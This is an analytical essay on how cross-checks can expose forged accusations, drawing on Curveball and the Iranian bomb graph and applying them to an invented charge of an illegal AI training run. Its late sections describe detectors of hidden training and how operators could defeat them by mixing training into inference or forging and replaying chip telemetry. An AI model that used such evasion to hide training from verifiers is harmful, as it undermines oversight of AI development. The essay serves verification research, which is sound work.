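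### A wall across the route

The claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories came from an Iraqi defector in Germany, a chemical engineer whom American agencies knew by the code name Curveball. According to the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched Iraq for weapons after the invasion, his main claims were that Iraq had built seven mobile production units, that three of them had begun making biological agents, and that the seven units were at six locations. In October 2002 the American agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had mobile laboratories. The estimate relied mainly on Curveball for that claim, according to a passage from the official inquiry quoted on the website 911plus.

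Satellite images contradicted part of his story. He described vehicles entering and leaving a depot for the laboratories at a particular place, but the images showed a wall there that would have blocked them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported in 2005 that analysts had explained the contradiction away by speculating that the wall was a temporary structure the Iraqis had put up to deceive American intelligence. The analysts thus treated an image that should have weakened Curveball's account as a sign that Iraq was hiding something.

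Analysts had good reason to expect concealment, because inspectors had discovered after the 1991 Gulf War that Iraq had hidden a large nuclear weapons programme from them. But the wall would have blocked Iraq's own lorries too. If the laboratories used that route, the Iraqis had to take the wall down and put it up again, and satellite images from other dates should sometimes have shown a gap. A wall that appeared in every image would therefore have counted against the deception theory as well as against Curveball.

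Even without such a test, the explanation should have lowered the analysts' confidence. Suppose they considered Curveball's account 80% likely before they saw the wall. Suppose also that Iraq had a 10% chance of building a removable wall at that spot if the account was true, and that an invented account had a 50% chance of running into some such obstacle. Bayes' rule would then lower the account's probability to 44%. An analyst who reasons that a deceiver would naturally build a wall there leaves it at 80%. These numbers are made up, but the mistake does not depend on them. The special explanation needed if a story is true is usually less likely than the contradiction would be if the story were false. Analysts who don't compare these probabilities can reconcile almost any story with almost any image.

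Other reports made the wall easier to discount. The Iraq Survey Group mentions an Iraqi civil engineer who described transportable facilities on trailers, and another source who described production systems on trailers and rail cars. These accounts supported the general idea of mobile laboratories, but they didn't show whether vehicles could use the route Curveball described and should not have restored confidence in him.

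German intelligence also had doubts about Curveball himself. By early 2001, it was telling the CIA that he was "out of control" and that it could not locate him. Before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the United Nations in February 2003, the CIA asked to speak to Curveball directly. According to the Los Angeles Times, a German official advised against it, called him crazy and suggested he had had a nervous breakdown. The commission, in another passage quoted on 911plus, found that the early signs pointed more to unstable behaviour than to a lack of credibility, and that analysts had discounted them. The commission thought the analysts should have been more sceptical and should have said so.

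The journalists Drogin and Goetz later interviewed five senior officials of the German service, who said they had warned the Americans that Curveball never claimed to have produced germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. That is hard to reconcile with his report that units had begun production, unless he was passing on what others had told him. The officials were also speaking after the war, when their service had good reason to distance itself from him. Still, if they are right, the American agencies were defending his account against a satellite image even though he had not claimed to witness any germ weapons being produced.

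The commission found that the mobile laboratories had not existed. In a passage quoted by the Arms Control Association, it said the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons.

The wall that contradicted Curveball's account is the most worrying case for anyone who hopes cross-checks will expose false accusations, because the analysts who found the contradiction attributed it to concealment and kept the accusation. An accuser could do the same with an alleged data centre that has too little visible cooling, by saying that the accused has hidden the heat. If the accuser cannot name any observation that would count against this explanation, it adds no support to the accusation.

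### Fifty kilotons or two million

On 27 November 2012, the Associated Press (2012) published a graph that it said showed Iranian computer simulations of a nuclear weapon. Officials from a country critical of Iran's nuclear programme had leaked it to support their argument that Iran must be stopped. They did so on condition that the news agency name neither them nor their country. A diplomat said the graph was among those the IAEA had cited in a report on Iran a year earlier. The simulations supposedly dated from 2008 and 2009. Iran denied any interest in nuclear weapons and had accused the United States and Israel of fabricating evidence.

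The graph had two curves, one for the energy a bomb releases and one for its power. Power is the rate at which energy comes out, so the curves must describe the same explosion:

Energy released so far = area under the power curve up to that moment

The energy curve rises and then levels off at the bomb's total yield, while the power curve is bell-shaped. The Associated Press confused the two in its article, which described a bell curve that peaked at just above 50 kilotons. A kiloton is a unit of energy, equal to about 4.2 × 10^12 joules, so the peak of a power curve cannot be measured in kilotons.

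The graph itself contained a different mistake, a peak power about 57,000 times too high. Its energy curve ended at about 50 kilotons, and most of that energy came out within roughly 0.3 microseconds, which gives an average power of 1.7 × 10^8 kilotons per second. The peak must be somewhat higher than the average. The physicists Butt and Dalnoki-Veress (2012) put it at about 3 × 10^8 kilotons per second, whereas the graph showed 1.7 × 10^13.

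They described this as a "nearly million-fold" error, which exaggerates the ratio between their own two figures by a factor of about 18. The exaggeration doesn't affect their argument, but it shows that trained physicists can misstate a number by more than a factor of ten, even in a public article about someone else's arithmetic.

If the power curve were right and the energy curve wrong, the bomb would yield nearly 2 million kilotons. The largest bomb ever tested, a Soviet one in 1961, yielded 57,000. In Associated Press' *Supposed Iranian nuke graph off; UN still worried*, David Albright, the head of ISIS, the institute that had measured the Syrian building, offered the simpler explanation that the power axis had the wrong unit. If the unit were joules per 10 nanoseconds instead of kilotons per second, the yield would be about 50 kilotons.

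| Basis | Peak power in kilotons per second | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Power axis as labelled, in kilotons per second | 1.7 × 10^13 | nearly 2 million kilotons |
| Power axis relabelled in joules per 10 nanoseconds | 4.1 × 10^8 | about 50 kilotons |
| Energy curve | about 3 × 10^8 | about 50 kilotons |

The correction works because one kiloton per second equals about 42,000 joules per 10 nanoseconds. Dividing 2 million kilotons by 42,000 gives 48. The last two rows still differ by a factor of about 1.4 in peak power, but values read off a crude drawing are imprecise. The fit suggests that whoever drew the graph had calculated one curve from the other, or both from one model, and then labelled an axis wrongly. It is a little weaker as evidence than it looks, because an analyst can try many combinations of energy and time units. But 10 nanoseconds is a natural choice, because weapons physicists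 use it as a unit called a shake.

A dossier on a training run could fail in the same way, because the same relation holds between a site's power in megawatts and its energy use in megawatt-hours. A site that never draws more than 30 MW cannot use more than 72 GWh in 100 days. If a dossier reported 100 GWh for that period, at least one of the figures would be wrong, whatever chips or cooling the site used. Investigators would still have to check for a confusion of units before calling the dossier a forgery.

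### Hoax, slip or simplification

Butt and Dalnoki-Veress concluded that the graph showed "either slipshod analysis or an amateurish hoax". They thought scientists working for a national weapons programme were unlikely to make such an error. The Arms Control Association's *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?* reports that they and Frank von Hippel of Princeton University also considered the graph simple enough for an advanced student course, and that similar diagrams had been openly published for decades.

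Their opponents did not deny the error. A senior diplomat told the Associated Press that the IAEA had noticed it soon after receiving the graph in 2011. He said the agency suspected that Majid Shahriari, an Iranian scientist, had deliberately altered the graph so that government officials could understand it. The agency also had a spreadsheet, thought to be Shahriari's, with data that did give a yield of 50 kilotons. One of the officials who had leaked the graph agreed that Shahriari had changed the axis. Albright said the explanation "made sense". Nobody could ask Shahriari, because assassins had killed him in 2010.

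This explanation has the same weakness as the temporary wall explanation, because it turns a fault in the evidence into a detail of the accusation. IPS's *Iranian Bomb Graph Appears Adapted from One on Internet* (2012) points out that nobody explained why officials would find an accurate graph harder to understand than one with a huge error. In Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012), Jeffrey Lewis, the nuclear weapons specialist who had followed the Syrian case, noticed that the Persian title mentions output, energy and a power pulse, but nothing plainly nuclear. Someone who wanted to help officials understand the graph would surely have told them what it showed.

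The spreadsheet adds little support. Butt told IPS that someone could have made it from the numbers used to draw the graph, and Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT, agreed that data points for the curves alone would mean nothing. Meta's emissions figures for Llama had the same defect. A spreadsheet with dated earlier versions, or with calculations that the graph did not show, would have been much better evidence.

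Both sides then turned to the shape of the curves. In a December 2012 reply for ISIS, Albright called the talk of a hoax unsupported by facts or analysis. He compared the graph with one in a 1972 paper from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory and found the shapes similar. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress answered in *A Graphic Distraction*, published in WMD Junction. They conceded that a change of units would repair the power axis, but they plotted both graphs on one time scale and found a second problem that relabelling the power axis cannot correct. Power in a fission explosion should peak after three or four shakes, as it does in the Los Alamos graph, but in the graph attributed to Iran it peaks after about 13.

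The slow rise is a stronger objection to the physics than the wrong unit because it concerns the calculation rather than the label. But it is no better as evidence of a hoax, since a weak model gives poor results whether an Iranian scientist or a forger runs it.

IPS had meanwhile found a closer match in a January 2009 journal article by Walter Seifritz, a retired Swiss nuclear engineer. His power curve had the same lopsided shape, for a bomb of about 18 kilotons. Kemp suspected that whoever made the graph had been told to search the literature, found the article and made their own plot from it. Butt thought a forger might have done the same, because a fake based on a simple public model would look plausible without revealing weapons secrets. The resemblance is therefore some evidence of the curve's source but almost no evidence of who copied it. If someone did copy it, the graph is unlikely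 to date from 2008, so its date is worth checking against the file's history.

The argument from incompetence also has a gap, because the error suggests a hoax only if forgers are more careless than weapons scientists, and nobody had evidence about that. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress consider the error unlikely for professional scientists in a national programme, but an intelligence service that wanted to frame Iran could presumably also find a physicist to check the units. Carelessness is not a reliable sign of forgery, as the wrong percentage in Meta's table on Llama showed.

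| Explanation of the wrong unit | What else should exist if it is true | What was public by early 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| An Iranian scientist made a slip | Working files with the right unit | Unnamed diplomats' description of a spreadsheet |
| The scientist changed the unit for officials | A briefing or slides that used the graph | Unnamed diplomats' word |
| Someone in Iran adapted a published graph | A file created after January 2009 on an Iranian computer | A resemblance to Seifritz's curve |
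| A forger adapted a published graph | A file created after January 2009 somewhere else | The same resemblance |

More careful arithmetic cannot show which of these rows is correct, because the numbers on the graph would be the same in all of them. Butt and Dalnoki-Veress acknowledge in WMD Junction that no technical analysis of the graph's content can clarify its origin, and that even a perfect match with the Los Alamos paper would not help. Albright likewise thought it too early to conclude from public information who had done the calculations, or why. The missing evidence concerned custody: which computer the file came from, who had copied it and whether anyone had changed it on the way.

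Accusers have reasons to withhold that kind of evidence. Hibbs (2012) explains in *Intel Inside* that a country may degrade its photographs before giving them to the IAEA, which makes them harder to authenticate. A government that shares a training log might similarly remove server names and exact times to protect a source. Doing so would also remove details that investigators could compare with meter readings or failure records. A vague dossier can look more consistent than a detailed one because it contains fewer numbers that could conflict. Hibbs concludes from his conversations that the IAEA had probably seen the graph before the leak and had debated internally whether it was genuine.

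Rejecting the graph would not have cleared Iran either. Lewis doubted that this diagram was real, but he saw very strong evidence that Iran had run a secret weapons programme until 2003. He also expected genuine documents of this kind to exist. A false document can support a true accusation, perhaps because it was made by someone who believes the charge and wants better proof. The uncertainty is a practical problem for the accused state. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed graph weakens case against Iran nuclear program* questions how Iran could come clean about a graph that somebody else had invented.

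## A constructed accusation: which single forgery fails first

The American official who accused DeepSeek gave too few figures to test, so this section uses an invented case with enough of them. An agreement prohibits training runs above 10^27 FLOP, the most permissive of the proposed limits. One government accuses another of breaking it by running 100,000 Nvidia GB200-generation accelerators for 90 days at a named site. Its dossier contains overhead images, power records, chip purchase records, a training log and a former employee's testimony. In each version of the case, the accuser has forged one of the five, and everything else investigators find accurately reflects what is at the site.

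### What 100,000 accelerators would need

Suppose the chips worked in 8-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation and the run made progress 90% of the time. Ninety days are 7.8 million seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 5 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.30 × 0.90 × 7.8 million seconds = 1.05 × 10^27 FLOP

That is only 5% above the limit, so the accusation depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports utilisation of about 43% in 8-bit arithmetic and 54% in 16-bit for a model of Llama 3.1 405B's size on up to 2,304 H100s. At 43% in 8-bit, the alleged run would reach 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. The accelerator is half as fast in 16-bit, so 54% utilisation would give 0.94 × 10^27 FLOP, just within the limit.

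The power needed is less uncertain. Epoch AI's factors for GB200 systems give 209 MW of IT power. An older method, described in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, multiplies the chips' power by 1.82 to cover all other IT equipment and gives 218 MW. The closest real match is the first two buildings at Abilene, where Epoch AI estimates 206 MW for about 100,000 GB200s. The other quantities follow from the ratios in the earlier cases.

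| What must exist | Basis | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Racks | 72 accelerators each | about 1,390 |
| IT power | 2.09 or 2.18 kW per accelerator | 209 to 218 MW |
| Site power | Peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 | 250 to 305 MW |
| Electricity over 90 days | From 76% of the servers' rating at a PUE of 1.09 to full load at 1.4 | 370 to 630 GWh |
| Cooling for the IT load alone | Units like those at Colossus 2 or at Google's Omaha building | about 124 chillers or 7 cooling towers |
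| Network switches | One for every 9 to 12.5 accelerators | 8,000 to 11,000 |
| Unexpected stops | Meta's published failure rates | 2,600 to 7,200 |
| Permanent staff | 30 to 340 per 100 MW | 75 to 1,000 |
| Cost of the computing equipment | $3.9 million per rack | $5.4 billion |

The cost per rack comes from Patel and Nishball and includes networking and storage. Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion in computing equipment per gigawatt of IT power gives the same total. A purchase that large should appear in someone's accounts, although a buyer could spread it across many intermediaries.

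The number of stops makes the 90% figure questionable. If 10% of the 90 days was lost to interruptions, each one lasted between two and five minutes on average, but Meta needed up to ten minutes for a full restart on 98,000 accelerators. The accused would have needed software that restarts only part of the job. Patel and Nishball also report that the copper connections inside GB200 racks were still unreliable after long testing, so the real number of stops could be higher than Meta's rates suggest.

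The dates also need checking. According to Patel and Nishball, even the most advanced operators had not yet completed a very large training run on GB200 racks by August 2025. If the dossier placed the run in spring 2025, the accused would have had to be ahead of the whole industry, using hardware that Oracle only began delivering to Abilene in June.

### A test from process engineering

Chemical plants have a similar problem. If a pipe splits in two, the flows in the branches must add up to the flow in the main pipe, but flow meters never agree exactly. Engineers have handled this since the 1960s with a method called data reconciliation. *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection* (Narasimhan and Jordache, 1999) is a standard textbook on it. Software adjusts the readings as little as possible until they balance, changing those from the least precise meters most. If the adjustments are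 much larger than the meters' normal errors, engineers look for a gross error, such as a broken meter or a leak.

Investigators can treat the channels of evidence as meters that all measure the number of accelerators. Honest estimates from each channel have some spread s. Since errors here are better expressed as ratios than as differences, s is the standard deviation of the estimate's natural logarithm. If two channels disagree by a factor k, then

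z = ln k / √(s₁² + s₂²)

The result, z, is the disagreement as a multiple of the honest error. If the errors follow a bell curve, two honest channels reach a z of 3 or more about once in 370 comparisons. Five channels make ten pairs, so a threshold of 3 would wrongly flag up to 3% of honest dossiers.

The spread for cooling comes from Epoch AI's estimate that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which corresponds to an s of 0.26. Meta's three failure rates for its training jobs have a spread of 0.51, though three figures from one company are weak evidence. The other values are assumptions. An s of 0.10 for chip records and metered power means 80% of honest estimates are within about 14% of the truth. An s of 0.86 for staff means 80% are within a factor of three, which seems fair because staffing ratios at Abilene and elsewhere differed widely.

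Now suppose the site really holds 33,000 accelerators and the accuser has forged purchase records for 100,000.

| Chip records compared with | Spread s | z for a threefold inflation | Inflation that gives z = 3 | Inflation caught nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metered power | 0.10 | 7.8 | 1.5 times | 1.8 times |
| Cooling equipment | 0.26 | 3.9 | 2.3 times | 3.3 times |
| Number of failures | 0.51 | 2.1 | 4.8 times | 9 times |
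| Staff | 0.86 | 1.3 | 13 times | 41 times |

The last column accounts for honest errors, which can also hide a forgery. If the true inflation is 1.5, the meter and the chip records will each be slightly off, and the measured z will fall below 3 in half of all cases. The method catches nine forgeries in ten only when the inflation is larger. In the staffing test, a forger could claim 40 times the real number of accelerators and still have a one in ten chance of passing.

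The threefold forgery would fail against both the meter and the cooling equipment. But the accuser may not need to exaggerate that much. On the same assumptions, a real site with 80,000 accelerators would complete 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is lawful. Forged records showing 100,000 accelerators would put it over the limit while inflating the count by a factor of only 1.25. Any site with between about 67,000 and 95,000 accelerators could be falsely accused in this way, even if investigators have a meter reading. If they have only images of the cooling equipment, the range starts at about 43,000. The test therefore protects a state well below the limit much better than one just under it.

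### How much depends on the assumptions

The results for metered power are the most sensitive, because 0.10 is realistic only if investigators know how much electricity the servers draw in practice. In Newkirk and colleagues' tests, estimates based on the manufacturer's rating were off by about a third. Suppose the dossier is true and the 100,000 accelerators averaged 76% of their rated power. An analyst who divided the meter reading by the rated power would find only 76,000, and that error alone would give a z of 1.9 against an honest accuser.

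| Changed assumption | Comparison with chip records | z for a threefold inflation | Inflation that gives z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts know only the servers' rating (s = 0.30) | Metered power | 3.5 | 2.6 times |
| Chip records are less reliable (s = 0.20) | Metered power | 4.9 | 2.0 times |
| Chip records are less reliable (s = 0.20) | Cooling | 3.3 | 2.7 times |
| 80% of cooling estimates are within a factor of 1.7 (s = 0.41) | Cooling | 2.6 | 3.6 times |
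| Staffing is twice as predictable (s = 0.43) | Staff | 2.5 | 3.8 times |

The fourth row is closer to Horinger, where the power estimates differed by a factor of 1.7. In that case, even threefold inflation would not reach the threshold on cooling alone. The order in which the comparisons expose a forgery changes less than the numbers do. Metered power stays ahead of cooling unless analysts have to rely on ratings, and staff stays behind cooling under all these assumptions. But if staffing were twice as predictable, staff would move ahead of the number of failures, which has a z of 2.1.

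The bell curve understates how often large errors occur. It implies that a z of 3.9 would occur by chance about once in 10,000 comparisons, but mistakes like Epoch AI's misreading of the cooling at Microsoft's Wisconsin site are surely more common. A high z is a good reason to look for an explanation, which could be a forgery or a misidentified machine.

### Finding the false channel

Two channels of evidence can show only that something is wrong. If purchase records list 100,000 accelerators but metered power use is consistent with only 33,000, the accuser may have forged the records, or the accused may have tampered with the meter. Investigators need a third channel to determine which of these happened.

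Process engineers find a faulty instrument by removing one at a time and checking whether the rest agree. If they do, the removed instrument is probably the faulty one. To measure agreement, the engineers calculate the value that best fits the readings, giving more weight to the precise ones, and then add up the squared deviations from it, each divided by the square of that instrument's spread. The next table applies this test to the threefold forgery, in which power, cooling and staff all indicate 33,000. The limit is the sum that unforged channels would exceed 5% of the time.

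| Channel removed | Remaining disagreement | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9 | 7.8 |
| Chip records | 0 | 6.0 |
| Metered power | 16.8 | 6.0 |
| Cooling | 60.8 | 6.0 |
| Staff | 64.5 | 6.0 |

Only removing the chip records resolves the conflict. The best fit to all four channels is about 55,000 accelerators, a wrong figure that none of the channels supports. Investigators who averaged the evidence would give the accuser part of what they wanted.

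In this example, the false channel can be identified almost entirely because of the cooling evidence. With only chip records, metered power and staff, removing the chip records brings the disagreement to zero, but removing the meter instead brings it down to 1.6, well under the limit of 3.8. Staff numbers are consistent with either the chip records or the meter being false. A rough count of chillers from satellite images is therefore valuable even if investigators already have a far more precise meter reading, because it can show whether to believe the meter.

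The method assumes that errors in the channels are independent. But the power and cooling estimates both depend on the watts per accelerator, so a wrong figure shifts both in the same direction. Suppose honest records list 144,000 H100s, which would also draw about 209 MW, and investigators wrongly convert the power as if the chips were GB200s. The meter and cooling data would then both imply 100,000 chips, and the true purchase records would look inflated. The z-score for the purchase records against the meter would be 2.6, close enough to the threshold that a small measurement error could push it over. Investigators should establish the type of chip before they estimate the number of chips from power or cooling.

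### An empty site, a smaller site and a lawful one

The accuser could lie about the site in three ways. The data centre may not exist, it may be smaller than alleged, or it may be as large as alleged but have done lawful work.

A site without a data centre is easy to expose. If the building is a warehouse that draws 1 MW, the dossier overstates its power by a factor of 209. The z-score is 38 when the dossier is checked against the meter and 6 when it is checked against the staff, so a headcount alone would reveal the forgery. Epoch AI identifies AI data centres by outdoor cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation appearing together. The Federation of American Scientists says that a large building surrounded only by lorries and loading bays is probably a warehouse.

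The accuser could reply that the accused hides the heat in a river or lake. By the formula used for the Syrian reactor at Dair Alzour, removing 209 MW with water that warms by 10°C takes about 5,000 litres per second, eight times the flow for that reactor. The site would need an intake, large pumps and an outlet, and the water downstream of the outlet would have to be warmer than the water upstream.

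A site that exists but is smaller than alleged is the case the test was built for, and the tables above give its limits.

If the accused operates 100,000 accelerators and used them to answer users' questions, every physical quantity in the dossier is correct. The ratio k is 1 and z is zero for every pair of channels. Only the purpose is false, so investigators have to find out what the chips were doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of the chips' work and a verifier re-runs samples of that work to check the register. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

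How much of the chips' time the accused must account for depends on the limit. If training could have reached 43% utilisation, the site could have performed 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in the 90 days. To show that a run above 10^27 was impossible, the accused would have to account for a little over a third of the chips' time. For a limit of 10^25, the share would rise to more than 99%, and for 10^24 to more than 99.9%, which no real register is likely to cover.

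The verifier would need a data centre that both sides trust, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes combining the re-runs with power meters, so that the declared work must add up to the total the meters imply, but notes that technical problems remain unsolved. Power meters installed for this purpose also can't measure a run that ended before the accusation. An innocent operator that kept no register would have to reconstruct months of work from whatever logs survived, and the accuser could dismiss those logs as forged.

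### What each check requires

The five kinds of evidence in the dossier differ in who can check them and how soon. Some earlier disputes show how long checks can take. Epoch AI answered Musk's claim about Colossus 2 the day after the press reported it, using images it already had. At Colossus 1, 24 days passed between the aerial photographs of 31 March 2025 and the thermal images that showed which turbines were hot. The IAEA rejected the Niger papers about a month after receiving them. Its inspectors reached Dair Alzour 60 days after the American briefing, with the consent of the Syrian government, which later refused further visits.

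| Forged evidence | Contradiction to expect | Check | Access needed | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead image | Genuine images from similar dates show different equipment | Compare with other satellite operators' archives | Money for images | A day to a few days if the archive has the right dates |
| Power records | The substation, turbines or cooling are too small | Measure the equipment in existing images, then ask the utility | None for images; the utility for its own records | Days from images; as long as permission takes from the utility |
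| Chip purchase records | Too little power and cooling, or no matching deliveries | Compare with meter readings and the supplier's accounts | The utility or the accused, and the supplier | Days from images; about a month for documents |
| Training log | Energy use, stops or step times don't fit other records | Compare with the meter, the weather and hardware returns | The grid operator and the hardware supplier | Probably months |
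| Staff testimony | The witness describes rooms, dates or colleagues wrongly | Compare with old images, interview others, inspect | The witness and the site | Two months or more |

The times in the last column are estimates. Most of each delay would come from getting permission, as the data may already exist. If a utility records power every 15 minutes, it has 8,640 readings for the 90 days, and an analyst could add them up in an afternoon. The same readings would be less useful for checking a log's list of failures. At Llama's failure rate, a run on 100,000 accelerators would stop about 4,200 times, so about half of the readings would contain a stop, and individual drops in power would be hard to tell apart.

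The Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most places about every five days, clouds permitting. Their pixels are ten metres wide, which is enough to see when builders cleared the land or finished a roof but not to count cooling fans. According to the Federation of American Scientists, identifying a data centre's equipment takes pixels of 50 cm or better, and a recent high-quality image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Older images are cheaper and easier to obtain. A government could afford either, but the price matters for journalists and small institutes, who did much of the checking at Memphis.

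Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images and video from drones to work out when a site started operating, but an accused government would probably not allow such flights.

The supplier's accounts are the best evidence against forged purchase records, but the supplier, Nvidia, is an American company. If the United States is the accuser, that evidence is in the accuser's country, and the accused can ask for it but can't compel anyone to produce it. Other governments would have to insist on seeing Nvidia's delivery records and not just the accuser's copies.

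Witness testimony is the hardest evidence to test by physical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective, while *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how loyal accomplices are and how well they can lie. Both papers discuss employees who conceal a violation. In a forged accusation, the accuser's own witness would be lying, and honest employees would contradict that witness. But employees of a government hiding a real run would also deny it, so denials are weak evidence without physical evidence to support them.

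### The order in which forgeries fail

A forged overhead image should fail first because anyone can compare it with another image without entering the country or estimating watts or fans. If the forger invented a row of 80 chillers, they would be missing from another operator's photograph from the same month. The accuser could claim that the chillers were installed and removed between the two dates, but machines of that size need foundations and pipes, and installing them leaves marks on the ground.

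Power records come next, because an analyst can compare the alleged megawatts directly with the visible substation, turbines and cooling without knowing what chips are inside. Purchase records are slightly harder to test from outside, because the analyst must first convert chips to megawatts and may assume the wrong chip generation.

A training log contains many numbers that analysts can compare, but its total FLOP only loosely indicates the number of chips. Patel and Nishball found that better software alone raised utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic from 34% to 54% in one year, on the same type of chip and for the same model. If s is 0.25 for an estimate based on a log's FLOP, a meter reveals inflation only if it is more than twofold.

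| Forged evidence, by speed of exposure | Inflation that gives z = 3, using cooling seen from above | With reliable records from the site |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead image | Any clear difference from a genuine image | The same |
| Power records | 2.3 times | Any difference from the utility's own records |
| Chip purchase records | 2.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Training log, total FLOP | 3.0 times | 2.2 times |
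| Staff testimony, headcount only | 15 times | 13 times |

The fastest checks miss moderate inflation, while the more sensitive ones require records held by the accused or its utility. A state that wants to refute a forgery that inflates by a factor of less than 2.3 therefore has a reason to release its meter readings early. But if it falsifies them, or others suspect that it has, investigators must again compare two channels and will need the cooling equipment to decide between them.

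The bottom row is about headcounts. Testimony that describes the building in detail can be refuted much sooner, as Curveball's account should have been when satellite images showed a wall across the route he described. Vague testimony is harder to refute. If the former employee says only that hundreds of people worked at the site, investigators will learn almost nothing by counting them.

### Images from before the accusation

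Images taken before the dispute have an advantage over nearly everything investigators can collect later, because neither side could yet have changed the site in response to it. After the accusation, the accuser can explain an empty hall by saying that the accused has removed the chips. The official who accused DeepSeek did something like this when he predicted that the company would remove signs of the chips' use. The accused can also actually alter the site, as Syria did when it relaid the pipes at Dair Alzour. A photograph taken in the middle of the alleged run avoids both problems.

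A dated image can also expose a forgery that is too small for the statistical test to detect. Suppose the dossier described a site with Abilene's construction history and alleged that 100,000 accelerators ran there from 1 September 2025. A satellite image from 26 September showed the first building apparently finished, with cars parked neatly beside it, but lorries and construction equipment still surrounded the second. At most half of the alleged accelerators could have been running. That twofold gap gives a z of only 2.5 against the cooling estimate, but the image disproves the claim without any estimate of cooling capacity.

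This check works only if an image happens to fall within the claimed run, though. Epoch AI's dated images of Abilene from June 2025 to July 2026 are between 68 and 126 days apart. If the dossier had placed the run from 1 October to 29 December, all 90 days would have fallen between the image of 26 September and the next one, on 15 January, when both buildings looked finished. Epoch AI dates the second building's start to 24 December, but it took that date from a state construction filing and used the images only to confirm that it was plausible. In a country that publishes no such filings, a claimed run of 90 days could fit into the gap unchallenged. The free ten-metre images might narrow the gap by showing when the roof was complete, but they would not show when the servers started.

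Parked cars gave a useful clue at Abilene in March 2026, but they are a weaker sign than construction equipment. The Federation of American Scientists warns that vehicles show only that staff are probably on site. Twenty cars could be parked beside a hall with 10,000 accelerators, one with 100,000, or one where a crew is still installing them.

Investigators may also find that nobody has studied the site before. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 78%, and most of the sites in it are in the United States. For a site elsewhere, analysts might have to buy a series of old images and identify the equipment from scratch, so the one-day reply to Musk would be a poor guide to how long an answer would take.

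The accuser can also buy old images before writing the dossier and use them to choose a site whose cooling and construction dates fit the charge. The most valuable images are therefore those the accuser had no access to, such as ones from another government's satellites or photographs that people near the site happened to take during the alleged run.

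## What cross-checking cannot settle

In the constructed case, investigators could catch a threefold exaggeration because it conflicted with an accurate meter reading or a row of chillers. Other false accusations are consistent with the physical evidence. The most serious are those against a data centre that has all the accelerators listed in the dossier but uses them for lawful work.

### Lawful work on the same machines

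Confirming that the equipment exists proves the accused could have carried out the training run. But if the site would look the same whether it trained a model or answered users' queries, its appearance shouldn't change anyone's estimate of which it did.

*Summary*, a plain-language account by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists ways to check a claim that chips do only inference, including compute accounting, which uses logs and re-runs, and sensors that measure power and network traffic from outside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers limits on the links between chips especially promising, because training requires far more communication than answering questions in text. In its example, groups of 128 chips have fast internal connections, but their links to other groups are too slow for training. A state that had accepted such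 limits could answer a charge of a 10^27 FLOP run by showing inspectors its wiring. The wiring would not answer a charge of breaking the strictest proposed limit, 10^24 FLOP, because a single group of 128 GB200 accelerators could reach it in about 45 days at 40% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic.

Several tests in 2026 used power draw and similar signals to identify training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a current probe clamped around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, its classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models it had not been trained on. When the operator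 mixed small training updates into inference, detection fell to 43% with the chip's own readings and to 48–88% with the probe, although an extra rule raised the probe's detection rate to at least 98%.

An honest operator that ran only inference could publish its chips' readings and still prove little to a hostile accuser. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that a chip's own readings pass through software the operator controls, so the operator could forge them or replay old ones. A probe that belongs to the verifier avoids this objection, but someone must install it before the alleged run.

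Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded permitted work on one H200, then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but if that rate held for each of 100,000 accelerators, an innocent site would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour.

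The method also depends on a complete and honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He considers this kind of failure more manageable because the verifier can see that something is wrong, but an accuser acting in bad faith could present the same alarms as evidence of training. The accuser could also dispute a clean result by claiming that the operator secretly trained a model during the recording, which can prevent the monitor from detecting training. Running some known training as a test exposes some faults of this kind, but not all.

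A meter for a whole site would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated such a meter and searched its readings for the rise and fall of power with each training step. They detected at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Ninety days contain 25,920 five-minute periods, so an innocent site would trigger about 260 false alarms, and an accuser could present any of them as evidence of training. Their test of a whole day's record raised only three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. Investigators should therefore refuse to judge excerpts the accuser has selected.

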